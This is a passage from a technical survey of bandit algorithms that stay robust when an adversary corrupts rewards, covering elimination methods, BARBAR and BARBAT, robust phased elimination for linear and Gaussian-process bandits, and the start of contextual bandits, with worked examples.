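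## How often should each action be repeated when there are only a few?

A learner with only a few actions can play each of them many times. If it knows the corruption budget C, it can calculate in advance how many plays are enough. If it does not know C, it can still limit the damage by choosing its actions at random, as long as the adversary is weak.

### Elimination when the budget is known

Lykouris and colleagues keep the ordinary elimination rule, which drops an action once its average trails another's by more than the two radii combined, but use the enlarged radius. After n plays of each remaining action, this is

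r(n) = √(L/n) + C/n, where L = log(2KT/δ)

With probability at least 1 − δ, every average stays within r(n) of its true mean. In that case, the learner never drops the best action, because it drops an action only when another action's average is more than 2r(n) higher. An action with a lower true mean cannot lead the best action by that much when each average is off by at most r(n).

The same two errors can hide at most 2r(n) of a bad action's gap, so the learner observes a difference of at least Δ − 2r(n). It drops the action once the observed difference exceeds 2r(n), which happens at the latest when r(n) falls below Δ/4. Allowing each term of the radius half of that gives two conditions:

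- for noise, √(L/n) ≤ Δ/8, so n ≥ 64L/Δ²
- for corruption, C/n ≤ Δ/8, so n ≥ 8C/Δ

The learner has to meet both, so it drops the action after about

n = max(64L/Δ², 8C/Δ)

plays. Each play costs Δ, which makes the regret from this action 64L/Δ or 8C, whichever is larger. Corruption therefore adds regret of order C per action, however small the gap, and of order KC in all, which matches the unavoidable loss against a strong adversary.

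The main theorem of Lykouris and colleagues for this algorithm has a term of C/Δ for each action, though they remark later in the paper that the smaller term C is enough. Their proof allows 6C/Δ² plays for corruption, which is 75 times as many as 8C/Δ when the gap is 0.01.

With two actions, a gap of 0.4, a horizon of 100,000 rounds, δ = 0.05 and a budget of 500, L is about 15.9. Controlling the noise requires about 6,360 plays of each action, and controlling the corruption requires 10,000, so the learner may play the worse action 10,000 times and lose 4,000 in reward. After that many plays of the better action, the adversary can have moved its average by at most 0.05.

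The wide radius also stops the attack in which an adversary corrupts a few early rewards. Averages of rewards between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1, so the learner cannot drop an action until 2r(n) is below 1. In this example that takes about 1,290 plays of each action, whatever rewards the learner sees.

The figure of 10,000 is for the worst case. If the adversary does nothing and the averages are close to the true means, the learner drops the worse action after about 3,700 plays, compared with about 400 with the ordinary radius. Protection against 500 units of corruption therefore requires extra plays even when there is no corruption. The learner must also know the corruption budget in advance, because it loses the guarantee if it sets C too low.

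### Layers that run at different speeds

Lykouris and colleagues avoid unnecessary losses when there is no corruption by running two copies of the elimination algorithm, one fast and one slow. Each copy keeps its own averages and play counts. In every round, the learner picks the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise, and the chosen copy plays its next action.

A weak adversary fixes its changes before the learner picks a copy, so on average only 1/C of the total corruption, at most one unit, reaches the slow copy. Lykouris and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the slow copy receives no more than ln(1/δ) + 3 units. For δ = 0.05 that is about six units, whether the budget is 500 or 50,000. The slow copy can therefore use a radius with a corruption term of order log(T)/n instead of C/n, while the fast copy uses the ordinary radius.

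Whenever the slow copy drops an action, the fast copy drops it too, but not the other way round. If the adversary tricks the fast copy into dropping the best action, the slow copy still has it, and will eventually remove the worse actions from both. Once the fast copy has no actions left, the learner plays one that the slow copy has kept.

Without corruption, the regret has the same order as that of ordinary elimination. Under attack, the learner may have to wait a long time for the slow copy. In the example with a budget of 500, the slow copy runs once every 500 rounds on average. Even if its averages are close to the true means, it needs about 740 plays of each action, which take about 740,000 rounds, more than seven times the horizon. If the adversary has misled the fast copy, the learner can keep playing the worse action until the end. With the wide radius, it would have dropped that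 action within 20,000 rounds.

When the corruption budget is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues use about log₂ T copies, called layers. In each round, the learner picks layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and the small remaining probability goes to layer 1. With a horizon of T = 100,000, there are about 17 layers. Layer 9 runs about once in 512 rounds, rarely enough to withstand a budget of 500. The learner does not need to identify layer 9 as the relevant one, because any layer that drops an action also removes it from every layer that runs more often.

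Up to a constant, the regret is at most

Σ [ (KC log(KT/δ) + log T) / Δ(a) ] × log(KT/δ)

where the sum runs over all actions except the best. The trouble with this bound is that it multiplies C by 1/Δ. Suppose there are ten actions, nine of them with a gap of 0.1, and the budget is 100. Leaving constants and logarithms aside, the regret is about 90 without corruption and 90,000 with it.

A strong adversary can defeat the layers altogether. After the fast layers have dropped the best action, only slower layers still play it. The adversary sees each of these plays, so it can use its whole budget to corrupt them.

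### Giving bad actions another chance

Gupta and colleagues replaced the layers with a single algorithm called BARBAR, short for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It divides the horizon into *epochs*, blocks of rounds whose schedule of plays the learner fixes at the start and whose data it analyses together. Each action has an estimated gap, which starts at 1. Epoch m then runs as follows:

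1. The learner plans λ/(estimated gap)² plays of each action, where λ = 1024 ln(8K log₂(T)/δ). The length of the epoch is the sum of these numbers.
2. In each round it draws an action at random, with probability equal to that action's share of the planned plays.
3. At the end of the epoch it divides each action's total reward by the planned number of plays to get an average.
4. It subtracts 1/16 of each action's old estimated gap from that action's average, and takes the highest result as its benchmark for the best reward.
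5. An action's new estimated gap is the benchmark minus the action's average, or 2^(−m) if that is larger.

The number of plays in step 1 keeps the noise in each average below 1/16 of the estimated gap. An action with an estimated gap of 0.5 gets 4λ plays, and one with an estimated gap of 0.1 gets 100λ. The minimum in step 5 prevents the learner from trusting a small gap too early, so no action can get more than 4λ plays in the second epoch or 16λ in the third. The best action's plays roughly quadruple each epoch, while those of a clearly worse action level off.

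The learner never eliminates an action permanently. Even an action that looks as bad as possible gets about λ plays in every epoch, so if the adversary has made the best action look bad, the learner soon collects new rewards that can correct the mistake.

The learner also discards all data except the last epoch's. That would be dangerous for an elimination algorithm, but here a bad average affects only the plan for the next epoch. To keep misleading the learner, the adversary has to corrupt that next epoch too, which is usually about four times as long.

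A corrupted epoch still has some effect on later ones, because a wrong estimate of the gap leads to the wrong number of plays, which makes the next estimate less accurate. Gupta and colleagues show that this error shrinks at least eightfold with each further epoch. The largest number of plays an action can get grows only fourfold, so the bound on the resulting regret at least halves with each epoch, and the total stays proportional to the original corruption.

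### Why random order helps

Suppose the learner shows an advert in 100 of 10,000 rounds, in a fixed order, and the adversary has a corruption budget of 50 units, enough to erase 50 clicks. The fixed order lets the adversary predict which rounds will show the advert. If the advert gets at least 50 clicks, the adversary can erase 50 of them and lower the observed click rate by 0.5.

Now suppose the learner shows the advert at random with a probability of 1% in each round. A weak adversary can prepare to erase a click in 50 rounds, but the advert has only a 1% chance of appearing in each of them. On average, the adversary erases half a click, which lowers the measured click rate by 0.005.

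In general, let the epoch have N_m rounds and let n be the planned number of plays of an action. If the adversary prepares changes to that action totalling C_m, about a share n/N_m of them takes effect. The average divides this by n:

(C_m × n/N_m) / n = C_m/N_m

The number of plays cancels out. Gupta and colleagues prove that with high probability the error from corruption is at most 2C_m/N_m, plus a small term that they count as noise. The factor of 2 allows for bad luck in the draws. For an epoch of 10,000 rounds and 50 units of corruption, the errors compare as follows:

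| Planned plays of the action | Noise (95% confidence) | Shift by a weak adversary, random order (2C_m/N_m) | Shift by a strong adversary (C_m/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 0.019 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Against a weak adversary, the learner can protect a rarely played action without playing it more often. It needs a long epoch and an unpredictable order of play, and it has to repeat the action only often enough to reduce the noise.

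Randomizing the order of plays does not protect the learner against a strong adversary. BARBAR would be very vulnerable to one because it plays an action that looks bad only about λ times per epoch, however long the epoch is. Wang and colleagues design separate algorithms for strong adversaries, with known and unknown corruption budgets.

### What BARBAR still loses

With probability at least 1 − δ, BARBAR's regret is at most of order

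KC + Σ (log T / Δ(a)) × log(K log(T)/δ)

The budget now adds to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying it. In the example with ten actions, gaps of 0.1 and a budget of 100, the bound falls from 90,000 to about 1,090, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

Those constants are large. In the earlier example with two actions and a horizon of 100,000, λ is about 8,800, and the first two epochs take up about 88,000 rounds. The learner plans to play both actions equally often in these epochs, so it starts to favour the better one only near the end. The bound is useful for understanding how regret grows over long horizons, but a practical version would need a much smaller λ.

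The factor K in the corruption term also reflects actual losses, since Gupta and colleagues construct a case in which BARBAR loses that much. One action always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. After a few epochs without corruption, the learner plays the good action almost all the time. The adversary then erases every reward from that action during one epoch of N rounds, using about N units of corruption. All actions now look equally good, so every estimated gap falls to the minimum. In the next epoch, the learner plans about 4N plays of each action. With ten actions, nine of which give no reward, it loses about 36N.

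The damage is so large because the adversary has lengthened the next epoch to about 40N rounds. Without corruption, it would have had about 4N, nearly all of them for the good action.

Gupta and colleagues found several cases where the learner can avoid the factor K. If it knows C, for example, it can lengthen each epoch with extra plays of the action that did best in the previous one. Because the order is random, these extra rounds dilute the corruption of every action. The corruption term is then of order C, up to logarithms, compared with KC for elimination with the wide radius. This is consistent with the lower bound of KC, which requires a strong adversary. A learner that knows the smallest gap, or the mean reward of the best action, can also avoid the factor K. Their paper left open whether a learner without such knowledge could do so.

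### Fixed epoch lengths

Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, answer the question with a modified algorithm, BARBAT. The name stands for "Bad Arms get Recourse, Best Arm gets Trust". The length of epoch m no longer depends on the rewards. It is always

N_m = K × λ_m × 4^(m−1)

rounded up to a whole number, where λ_m is a slowly growing version of λ. This is long enough even if every action needs the maximum number of plays. As in BARBAR, the learner plans λ_m/(estimated gap)² plays of each action, except for the one with the highest average in the last epoch. That action gets all the remaining rounds.

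In the example with ten actions, the epoch that the adversary wants to corrupt would now last about 10N rounds, and the learner would take the good action in most of them. To make all actions look equal, the adversary has to prepare changes in nearly all of these rounds, for a total corruption of about 10N. The learner still loses about 36N in the next epoch, but this is now 3.6 times the total corruption, down from 36 times. With a hundred actions, the ratio would be about 4, compared with nearly 400 under BARBAR. Hu and Chen show that each epoch is between 4 and 14/3 times as long as the one before, whatever the adversary does.

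Giving the spare rounds to a single action is risky if that action is not the best. If its gap is Δ, the adversary must have shifted the averages by an amount of order Δ to put it in the lead, which takes roughly ΔN_m units of corruption when the order of play is random. The learner then loses at most Δ per round in the next epoch, or about 4.7ΔN_m in total, which is again proportional to the corruption.

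Noise can also make the wrong action look best. Hu and Chen therefore give each epoch its own error probability, at most one divided by the epoch's length. If the confidence bounds fail, the learner can lose at most the whole epoch's reward, so the average loss from such failures is at most one unit of reward per epoch. The learner also no longer needs to know the horizon, which BARBAR uses to set λ.

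BARBAT's expected regret is at most of order

C + Σ log(T) log(KT)/Δ(a) + K log(1/Δ) log(K/Δ)/Δ

where the Δ without an action is the smallest positive gap. The last term covers early epochs in which the learner cannot yet tell close actions apart and may give the spare rounds to the wrong one. It does not grow with T, but it can be large. Consider ten actions, one with a gap of 0.01 and eight with a gap of 0.5, over a million rounds. Leaving constants aside, the middle term is about 26,000 and the last about 32,000.

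A similar algorithm with fixed epochs, developed at about the same time, uses one error probability throughout. Hu and Chen give its bound as C + K log²(T)/Δ, and the second term is about 190,000 in this example. The constants in their own proof are also large. C is multiplied by 2,880, so when C is 500 the bound exceeds 1.4 million, far more than a learner could lose in 100,000 rounds.

Hu and Chen list methods that removed the factor K before BARBAT did. These methods belong to a family called *follow the regularised leader* and reach C + Σ log(T)/Δ(a), which is better than BARBAT's bound by a logarithm. They solve an optimisation problem in every round to set the probability of each action. BARBAT computes its probabilities once per epoch from a simple formula, which takes less computation and makes it easier for several learners to share the work.

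Hu and Chen tested a cooperative version of BARBAT in which ten learners pool their rewards. They used 12 or 16 actions, a budget of 2,000 or 5,000 units and 50,000 rounds, and averaged the results over 50 trials. Cooperative BARBAT had lower regret than every alternative tested, and its regret rose the least when the budget increased.

The BARBAR learners in this experiment worked alone. According to Hu and Chen's theory, pooling the rewards of ten learners should reduce each one's regret about tenfold, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fixed epoch lengths. BARBAT also had lower regret than its rivals in two other sets of experiments, where the learner sees the rewards of several actions at once, but BARBAR was not among them. The evidence that fixed epochs remove the factor K therefore comes only from the proof.

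## How can a learner repeat actions when there are too many to try?

Methods designed for a few actions play each action many times before dropping it. A shop with 10,000 products and 10,000 rounds cannot do this, because it can show each product only once. If the products have nothing in common, the shop cannot avoid this problem, because the unavoidable loss against a strong adversary grows with the number of actions. But actions often have something in common. For example, adverts of similar size and position get similar numbers of clicks, and a small change in price has a small effect on sales. The learner can then play a few informative actions many times and use the results to predict the rewards of the others.

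### Choosing which actions to play

In a linear bandit, the learner has to find the weights of d known features. Suppose 100 adverts have two features each. One advert has the features (1, 0), so its click rate equals the first weight, and another has (0, 1), so its click rate equals the second. The learner can show only these two adverts and still predict the click rates of the other 98. For an advert with the features (0.6, 0.6), the prediction is 0.6 times the sum of the two average click rates observed.

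In the earlier example with 100 unrelated adverts, the learner could play each advert 100 times in 10,000 rounds, so 50 units of corruption could move an average by 0.5. Here the learner can play each of two adverts 5,000 times, so the same 50 units can move either average by at most 0.01, and the prediction for the (0.6, 0.6) advert by at most 0.006.

The accuracy of the learner's predictions depends on which actions it picks. Suppose an advert's click rate is proportional to its size, and the largest advert is ten times the size of the smallest. An error of 0.01 in the measured click rate of the largest advert becomes an error of 0.001 in the prediction for the smallest, whereas the same error in measuring the smallest becomes an error of 0.1 in the prediction for the largest. Errors from noise and corruption both scale in this way.

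An *optimal design* is the division of plays that makes the least certain prediction as certain as possible. It gives each action a a share ζ(a) of the plays, and the shares add up to 1. Writing each action as a column of its features, let

Γ = Σ ζ(a) a aᵀ

If the learner makes n plays in these proportions and the noise has variance 1, its prediction for an action b has variance bᵀΓ⁻¹b / n. The optimal design minimises the largest value of bᵀΓ⁻¹b over all actions. In the example with two features, half the plays go to each of the two adverts, so bᵀΓ⁻¹b is 2 for both of them and 1.44 for the (0.6, 0.6) advert.

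Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the smallest possible maximum is exactly d, the number of features. Some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different actions. With five features, the learner can restrict its plays to 15 actions and keep the variance of every prediction at or below 5/n, whether the list has 50 actions or a million.

### Robust Phased Elimination

Bogunovic and colleagues combine such a design with the enlarged confidence radius in an algorithm called Robust Phased Elimination. It keeps a list of actions that could still be the best and runs in epochs. An epoch with base length m has five steps:

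1. The learner computes a near-optimal design for the remaining actions. A fast method finds one in which the largest value of bᵀΓ⁻¹b is at most 2d and the number of selected actions is at most m₀ = 4d(log log d + 18).
2. It plays each selected action ⌈m × max(ζ(a), ν)⌉ times, where the brackets mean rounding up. The number ν is the *truncation parameter*, the minimum share of the base length that every selected action gets.
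3. It averages the rewards of each action and fits the feature weights to these averages, using data from this epoch only.
4. It predicts the reward of every remaining action, including those it did not play, and drops any action whose prediction is below the highest one by more than

   2√(4d log(1/δ)/m) + (2C/(νm)) × √(4d(1 + νm₀))

5. It doubles m and starts the next epoch.

In step 4, the first term of the threshold covers noise and the second covers corruption.

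The truncation parameter ν matters because a design can give an action a tiny share. Without truncation, an action with a share of 0.0001 would be played four times at a base length of 37,000, and four units of corruption would move its average by 1. Bogunovic and colleagues set ν = 1/m₀. With five features, m₀ is about 370, so every selected action gets at least 100 plays at the same base length.

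A larger ν would make each average harder to corrupt, but the learner would spend more rounds on actions that add little information. With ν = 1/m₀, the minimum adds at most one base length to the epoch, because each of the at most m₀ selected actions needs at most m/m₀ extra plays.

### From the minimum count to the regret

The second term of the threshold comes from a bound on how far an adversary can move a prediction. Let u(a) be the number of plays of action a in the epoch, u the total number of plays, and C_a the total corruption of action a's rewards. Let G = Σ u(a) a aᵀ. Corruption then moves the prediction for action b by

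Σ u(a) × (C_a/u(a)) × bᵀG⁻¹a

The fraction C_a/u(a) is the shift in action a's average. It can't exceed C/(νm), because C_a is at most C and every selected action gets at least νm plays. The remaining factors measure how strongly these averages influence the prediction for b. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits their sum:

Σ u(a) |bᵀG⁻¹a| ≤ √(u × bᵀG⁻¹b)

The design keeps bᵀG⁻¹b below 2d/m, and with ν = 1/m₀ the epoch has at most 4m plays. The prediction therefore moves by at most

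(C/(νm)) × √(8d) = C m₀ √(8d) / m

Since m₀ is roughly proportional to d, this is of order d^(3/2) C/m. Comparing two predictions doubles the possible error, which gives the second term of the threshold.

An action that survives an epoch has a gap of at most four times the error in a single prediction. The next epoch has a base length of 2m and lasts at most 8m rounds. When we multiply the possible loss per round by the number of rounds, m cancels out of the corruption term. The adversary can therefore cause a loss of order d^(3/2) C in each epoch, however long it is, and there are at most log₂ T epochs. The noise term shrinks only like 1/√m, so its contribution grows with the epoch length and the last epoch dominates. With high probability, the regret is of order

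√(dT log K) + d^(3/2) C log T

leaving aside smaller logarithmic factors.

The number of actions K now appears only inside a logarithm. With five features and 10,000 actions, the corruption term is about 11C log T, compared with about 10,000C for elimination with unrelated actions. No algorithm can reduce the term below order dC against a strong adversary.

A second version of the algorithm does not need to know C. It replaces C in the threshold with a guess that is capped in early epochs and later halves each epoch. Once the guess falls below C, the adversary may be able to remove the best action, but only if a remaining action is nearly as good. That action is worse by at most order Cm₀√d/m per round, and by then no more than about m × C/(m₀√d) rounds are left. Multiplying the two bounds gives additional regret of order C².

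### Does the threshold work at a realistic scale?

Bogunovic and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated problems with five features, 50 actions, 40,000 rounds and a budget of 150. If they had used the formulas from their theorem for a known budget, the learner would not have eliminated any actions. The base length starts at 370 and doubles, so the longest epoch that can finish within 40,000 rounds has a base length of 11,840. At that length, the corruption term of the threshold is about 59, but the true rewards in this model differ by at most 2. The term falls to 2 only at a base length of about 350,000.

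The version for an unknown budget sets a threshold low enough to eliminate actions, because its guess for C never exceeds about 0.04 at this horizon. But the theorem covers only budgets up to roughly that value, and the adversary's budget was 150.

The researchers therefore changed the formulas for the tests. They started with a base length of 5, set ν to 0.05, and no longer divided the corruption term by ν. They also started the guess at 200 and lowered it to 40,000/2^h in epoch h, counting epochs from zero. These settings are sensible for an experiment, but the theorem does not cover them.

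The main tests used the version that does not know C. The adversary waited until the guess fell below 150, in the tenth epoch, at a base length of 2,560. In one attack, it reversed the sign of every action's mean reward. In others, it pushed the rewards of the three or five best remaining actions down to −1. For comparison, the researchers ran Thompson sampling and LinUCB, a form of UCB for linear rewards, with attacks starting in the first round.

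All the algorithms had similar average regret at the end of the horizon, but the results of LinUCB and Thompson sampling varied widely because they did well when an attack failed and badly when it succeeded. In the worst two of ten trials, their regret was still rising linearly at the end, while the regret of Robust Phased Elimination had flattened out. The pattern was much the same in the worst four of 40 trials. A learner that knew C performed similarly under attack and had considerably lower regret when there was no attack.

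The tests had 40,000 rounds and 50 actions, enough to play each action 800 times, so they did not cover cases where repetition is difficult. They support the claim that the algorithm resists these attacks more reliably than its rivals, but only the proof supports its advantage for very long lists of actions.

### A smaller corruption term

Most of the excess in the threshold comes from a step in the proof that allows the adversary to apply the full budget C to every selected action at once, although the total corruption across all actions can't exceed C.

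Counting the budget only once gives a much smaller bound. A single unit of corruption on action a moves the prediction for action b by |bᵀG⁻¹a|, which the design limits to 2d/m. The whole budget can therefore move a prediction by at most 2dC/m, the same limit as for an average of m/(2d) plays. With five features, a budget of 150 and a base length of 37,000, this bound is about 0.04, compared with 9.5 for the original.

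The smaller bound does not depend on a minimum number of plays, because an optimal design already limits how much any single reward can influence any prediction. An action gets few plays only if changing its rewards would have little effect on the predictions for other actions and on its own prediction, which also uses the rest of the data.

Averaging each action's rewards first does not change the estimate. Fitting the weights to these averages, with each counted once for every play of its action, gives the same result as ordinary least squares on the individual rewards. The protection therefore comes from the number of plays and how the learner distributes them.

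Liu and colleagues use this tighter reasoning in their Randomized Phased Elimination. In every round of an epoch, the learner draws an action at random from the optimal design, with no truncation. The corruption term in its threshold is 2dC/m, and its regret is at most of order

d√T + dC log T

In 2022, a method that weights rewards instead of repeating actions had already achieved a corruption term of order dC, according to Di and Gu's comparison of bounds for linear bandits. Both corruption terms match the unavoidable loss up to logarithmic factors.

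Random draws help further if the adversary is weak, because the average influence of an action on a prediction then matters more than the largest. For an optimal design, the largest possible influence is d/m per unit of corruption, but the average is at most √d/m. Liu and colleagues obtain a corruption term of order √d C log T in this case. They also prove that no algorithm with a fixed rule can do better than order dC, even against a weak adversary. To get the better bound, the learner must know the budget and that the adversary is weak.

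### When rewards vary smoothly

Suppose the shop is choosing a price from infinitely many options. There may be no short list of features that determines sales, but if the product sells well at 20, it probably sells well at 20.10 too. A *kernel* assigns each pair of actions x and x′ a number k(x, x′) that measures how similar their rewards should be.

A *Gaussian process* is a probability model for unknown functions. It combines the kernel with the rewards the learner has seen to give each action x a predicted reward and a standard deviation σ(x). The standard deviation is small for actions the learner has played often and for similar actions. A bandit algorithm that uses this model to choose actions is a *Gaussian process bandit* algorithm. Its guarantees require the true reward function to be smooth in the sense the kernel defines.

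The standard deviation depends on which actions the learner has played but not on the rewards it received. The learner can therefore plan a whole epoch before it begins, and the adversary cannot influence the plan after that.

Gaussian process bandits do not have a fixed number of features d. Their regret bounds use the *maximum information gain* instead:

γ_T = the largest possible value of ½ ln det(I + K_T/λ) for any T plays

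Here K_T is the table of similarities between all pairs of plays, and λ is the noise variance the model assumes. For one action with n plays and k(x, x) = 1, the determinant is 1 + n/λ, so each further play of that action increases its logarithm by less. For several unrelated actions, the determinant is the product of these values, so playing a new action increases the logarithm much more. The information gain measures how much any T plays can reveal about the reward function.

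How fast γ_T grows depends on the kernel. For linear rewards, it is of order d log T. For the squared exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions, it grows like (log T)^d, where d is now the number of quantities that define an action, such as price and advert size. For the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, γ_T grows like T^(d/(2s+d)), where a larger s means a smoother function.

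### Switching actions rarely

A common way to explore with a Gaussian process is to play the most uncertain action in every round. After each play, a different action usually becomes the most uncertain, perhaps a slightly different price. The learner therefore tries many actions but plays each one very few times.

Bogunovic and colleagues (2022) solve this problem with an algorithm called Robust GP Phased Elimination (RGP-PE). When planning an epoch, the learner selects the most uncertain action and keeps selecting it until det(I + K/λ) has grown by more than a factor η since the last switch. It recalculates the uncertainties only after that, and then chooses again.

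With several unrelated actions, λ = 1 and η = 2, the determinant starts at 1. It rises to 2 after one play of the first action and to 3 after two. It has then more than doubled, so the learner switches. The learner plays each of the other actions twice as well, then returns to the first. That action now needs four more plays before the determinant more than doubles again, and eight more on the next return, so the runs become longer as data accumulate.

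This rule limits how many different actions an epoch can contain. After n switches, the determinant has grown by a factor of at least ηⁿ. Half its logarithm can't exceed the information gain, so

½ n ln η ≤ γ_T, which gives n ≤ 2γ_T/ln η

Each switch introduces at most one new action, so the learner tries at most about 2γ_T/ln η different actions in an epoch, even if it could choose from infinitely many. With η = e and an information gain γ_T of 20, the limit is about 40.

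Postponing the recalculation does little harm. Bogunovic and colleagues show that the learner's uncertainties, even when out of date, are never more than √η times the current ones.

Once the plan is complete, the learner truncates it as in the linear algorithm, so that each selected action gets at least a share ν = ln η/(2γ_T) of the base length m. In the example with 40 actions and a base length of 16,000, the learner plays each action at least 400 times. The epoch lasts at most 3m rounds. At the end, the learner drops every action whose highest plausible reward is below another action's lowest.

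### How much the confidence radius must grow

Without corruption, the true reward of an action lies within βσ(x) of its prediction with high probability, where β is a multiplier that sets the level of confidence. The 2022 paper extends this radius by the same reasoning as in the linear case. With u_min again the number of plays of the least-played action, no average can shift by more than C/u_min. Cauchy–Schwarz then limits the combined influence of the averages on the prediction to √u × σ(x)/√λ. The enlarged confidence radius is

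(β + C√u/(u_min √λ)) × σ(x)

The paper states the result with λ, but its proof gives √λ. The two are equal when λ = 1, the value used in its experiments.

An epoch has at most 3m plays and u_min is at least νm, so the corruption term in the brackets is of order Cγ_T/√m. The standard deviation σ(x) is at most of order √(γ_T/m) for every action still on the list. Their product is of order Cγ_T^(3/2)/m. Multiplying by the length of the next epoch again cancels m, and for a finite list of actions the total regret is of order

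√(Tγ_T) + Cγ_T^(3/2)

up to logarithmic factors.

Three of the same researchers introduced an earlier algorithm, RGP-UCB, in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020). It applies the UCB rule with an enlarged radius, multiplying σ(x) by β + C/√λ regardless of how often the learner has repeated its actions. Over T rounds, the standard deviations of the played actions sum to at most order √(Tγ_T), so the corruption term in the regret is of order C√(Tγ_T).

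The newer term is smaller when γ_T is less than √T. The table below gives the factor multiplying C in each bound for the squared exponential kernel and 50,000 rounds, with all constants set to 1 and γ_T = (log T)^d.

| Dimensions | γ_T | RGP-PE: γ_T^(3/2) | RGP-UCB: √(Tγ_T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 36 | 736 |
| 2 | 117 | 1,270 | 2,420 |
| 3 | 1,270 | 45,100 | 7,960 |

In three dimensions, the newer bound becomes better only after about 24 million rounds. This figure is rough because the real constants are unknown, but it shows that a bound that is better for very large T may not be better at the scale of an experiment.

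For the Matérn kernel, the newer corruption term grows more slowly with T if the smoothness s is greater than d/2. For rougher functions, the older term grows more slowly, but the rest of the older bound then exceeds T, so that bound guarantees nothing.

The 2022 paper also considers the shortcut of approximating the smooth function with a finite number of features and running Robust Phased Elimination on those. For the squared exponential kernel, this gives a regret bound similar to RGP-PE's. For the Matérn kernel, the bound is worse because a good enough approximation needs too many features. With one dimension, s = 2 and 50,000 rounds, it needs about T^(1/4) ≈ 15 features, while the information gain, which RGP-PE's bound uses instead, is about T^(1/5) ≈ 9. Raising both to the power 3/2 gives corruption terms of 58C for the shortcut and 26C for RGP-PE, again ignoring constants.

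### How the algorithms performed

Bogunovic and colleagues compared RGP-PE with RGP-UCB and with GP-UCB, a standard Gaussian process algorithm with no protection against corruption. One test function was a smooth random surface over a grid of 100 points. The other came from a simulated robot that pushes an object towards a target. Each of the robot's 100 possible actions specified its position and how long it pushed, and the reward was higher the closer the object came to the target. They ran ten trials for each case, and each trial lasted 50,000 rounds with a corruption budget of 50 or 100.

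They used five attacks:

- *Clipping* lowered the rewards outside a target region until they were all below the best reward inside it.
- *Aggressive subtraction* took a fixed amount off every reward outside that region.
- *Top-3* and *Top-5* pushed the rewards of the three or five best remaining actions down to −1.
- *Flip* reversed the sign of the reward.

With a budget of 50 on the random surface, GP-UCB's regret grew linearly under every attack except the flip attack. With a budget of 100 on the robot task, the Top-3 and Top-5 attacks had the same effect. RGP-PE withstood all five attacks on both functions and had narrowed the list to a single action by the end of its 13th epoch.

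RGP-UCB also withstood every attack, and it usually had lower regret than RGP-PE. The researchers suggest that the analysis of RGP-UCB may overstate its regret, which could actually grow as slowly as RGP-PE's bound. They also suggest that the constants in RGP-PE's regret may outweigh its better growth rate within 50,000 rounds.

Both algorithms performed about as well as before when the attacks began later, after RGP-PE had eliminated its first action or RGP-UCB had effectively ruled one out. The only exceptions were two trials of RGP-PE on the robot task, with a budget of 100 and the Top-5 attack, in which the last remaining action was slightly worse than the best.

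As in the linear experiments, the algorithms did not use the theoretical confidence radii. The researchers found RGP-PE's corruption term too cautious and replaced it with 0.1 × C/√u, which, at their setting of ν = 0.5, is at least 20 times smaller than the term the proof requires. They also reduced RGP-UCB's corruption term to a tenth. The tests therefore show that both algorithms can resist these five attacks with less protection than the theory requires, but a cleverer adversary might still defeat them.

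### Has the bound improved since 2022?

Bogunovic and colleagues ended their paper by asking how far the term Cγ_T^(3/2) could be reduced, especially for the Matérn kernel. Later papers have mostly addressed other problems.

*Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (2025) limits how many rewards the adversary can change, but not by how much. This protects against a single enormous change, which a bound based on the total size of the changes cannot do. One of its algorithms keeps regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, T, with up to order T^(1/4) corrupted rewards, and another does so with up to order T^(1/7). For 50,000 rounds, these are about 15 and 5 rewards, ignoring constant factors. In experiments, the algorithms tolerated around T^(1/3), or 37.

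In *Near-Optimal Regret in Adversarial Kernel Bandits*, Zhang, Scarlett and colleagues (2026) let an adversary choose a new smooth function in every round, and they nearly match the best regret for a fixed function. Their adversary must change the rewards of similar actions in similar ways, whereas a corrupting adversary can alter a single observed reward as it likes. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) assumes only that rewards cannot change too quickly between neighbouring actions. It gives algorithms for weak and strong adversaries whose corruption budget is unknown, but a gap remains between the algorithms' regret and the proven minimum.

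*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) comes closest to an improvement. Its algorithm gives less weight to rewards from uncertain actions and works for a broad class of nonlinear functions. The corruption budget adds to the ordinary regret, and for linear rewards the regret bound nearly matches the minimum possible.

The calculation that improved the linear bound also appears to work for smooth rewards. One unit of corruption on an action x′ can move the prediction for x by at most σ(x)σ(x′)/λ. After an epoch of base length m, the standard deviations σ(x) and σ(x′) are at most of order √(γ_T/m), so the whole corruption budget C can move a prediction by at most order Cγ_T/m. The corruption term in the regret would then be of order Cγ_T log T, smaller than the 2022 bound by a factor of about √γ_T. This is a short calculation from inequalities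 in the 2022 paper, not a published theorem. If it is correct, the bound requires neither rare switching nor a minimum number of plays, because many plays of similar actions protect a prediction as much as repeated plays of one action do.

Robust Phased Elimination and RGP-PE both need the same actions to stay available for a whole epoch. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) points out that elimination methods for linear bandits rely on a fixed, finite list of actions. A platform whose available adverts change at every page view cannot schedule 5,000 plays of one advert.

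## What if the learner cannot repeat the same action?

Many platforms never face the same choice twice. When a page loads, the platform picks an advert for a particular visitor at a particular time of day, and both affect the chance of a click. In a *contextual bandit*, the learner gets a new list of options each round, and each option's features describe the advert, the visitor and the time. The learner can still use old data, because the weights that turn features into click rates stay the same. Regret is measured against the best option available in each round.

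Robust Phased Elimination cannot schedule repeated plays in this setting. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) replaces the schedule with a rule for how much weight to give each reward.

### Counting plays of similar actions

Without exact repeats, the learner needs another measure of how much its data reveal about an option. Write each option as a column x of d features and let

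V = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over all past plays and λ is a small positive constant. The uncertainty about an option is

s(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x)

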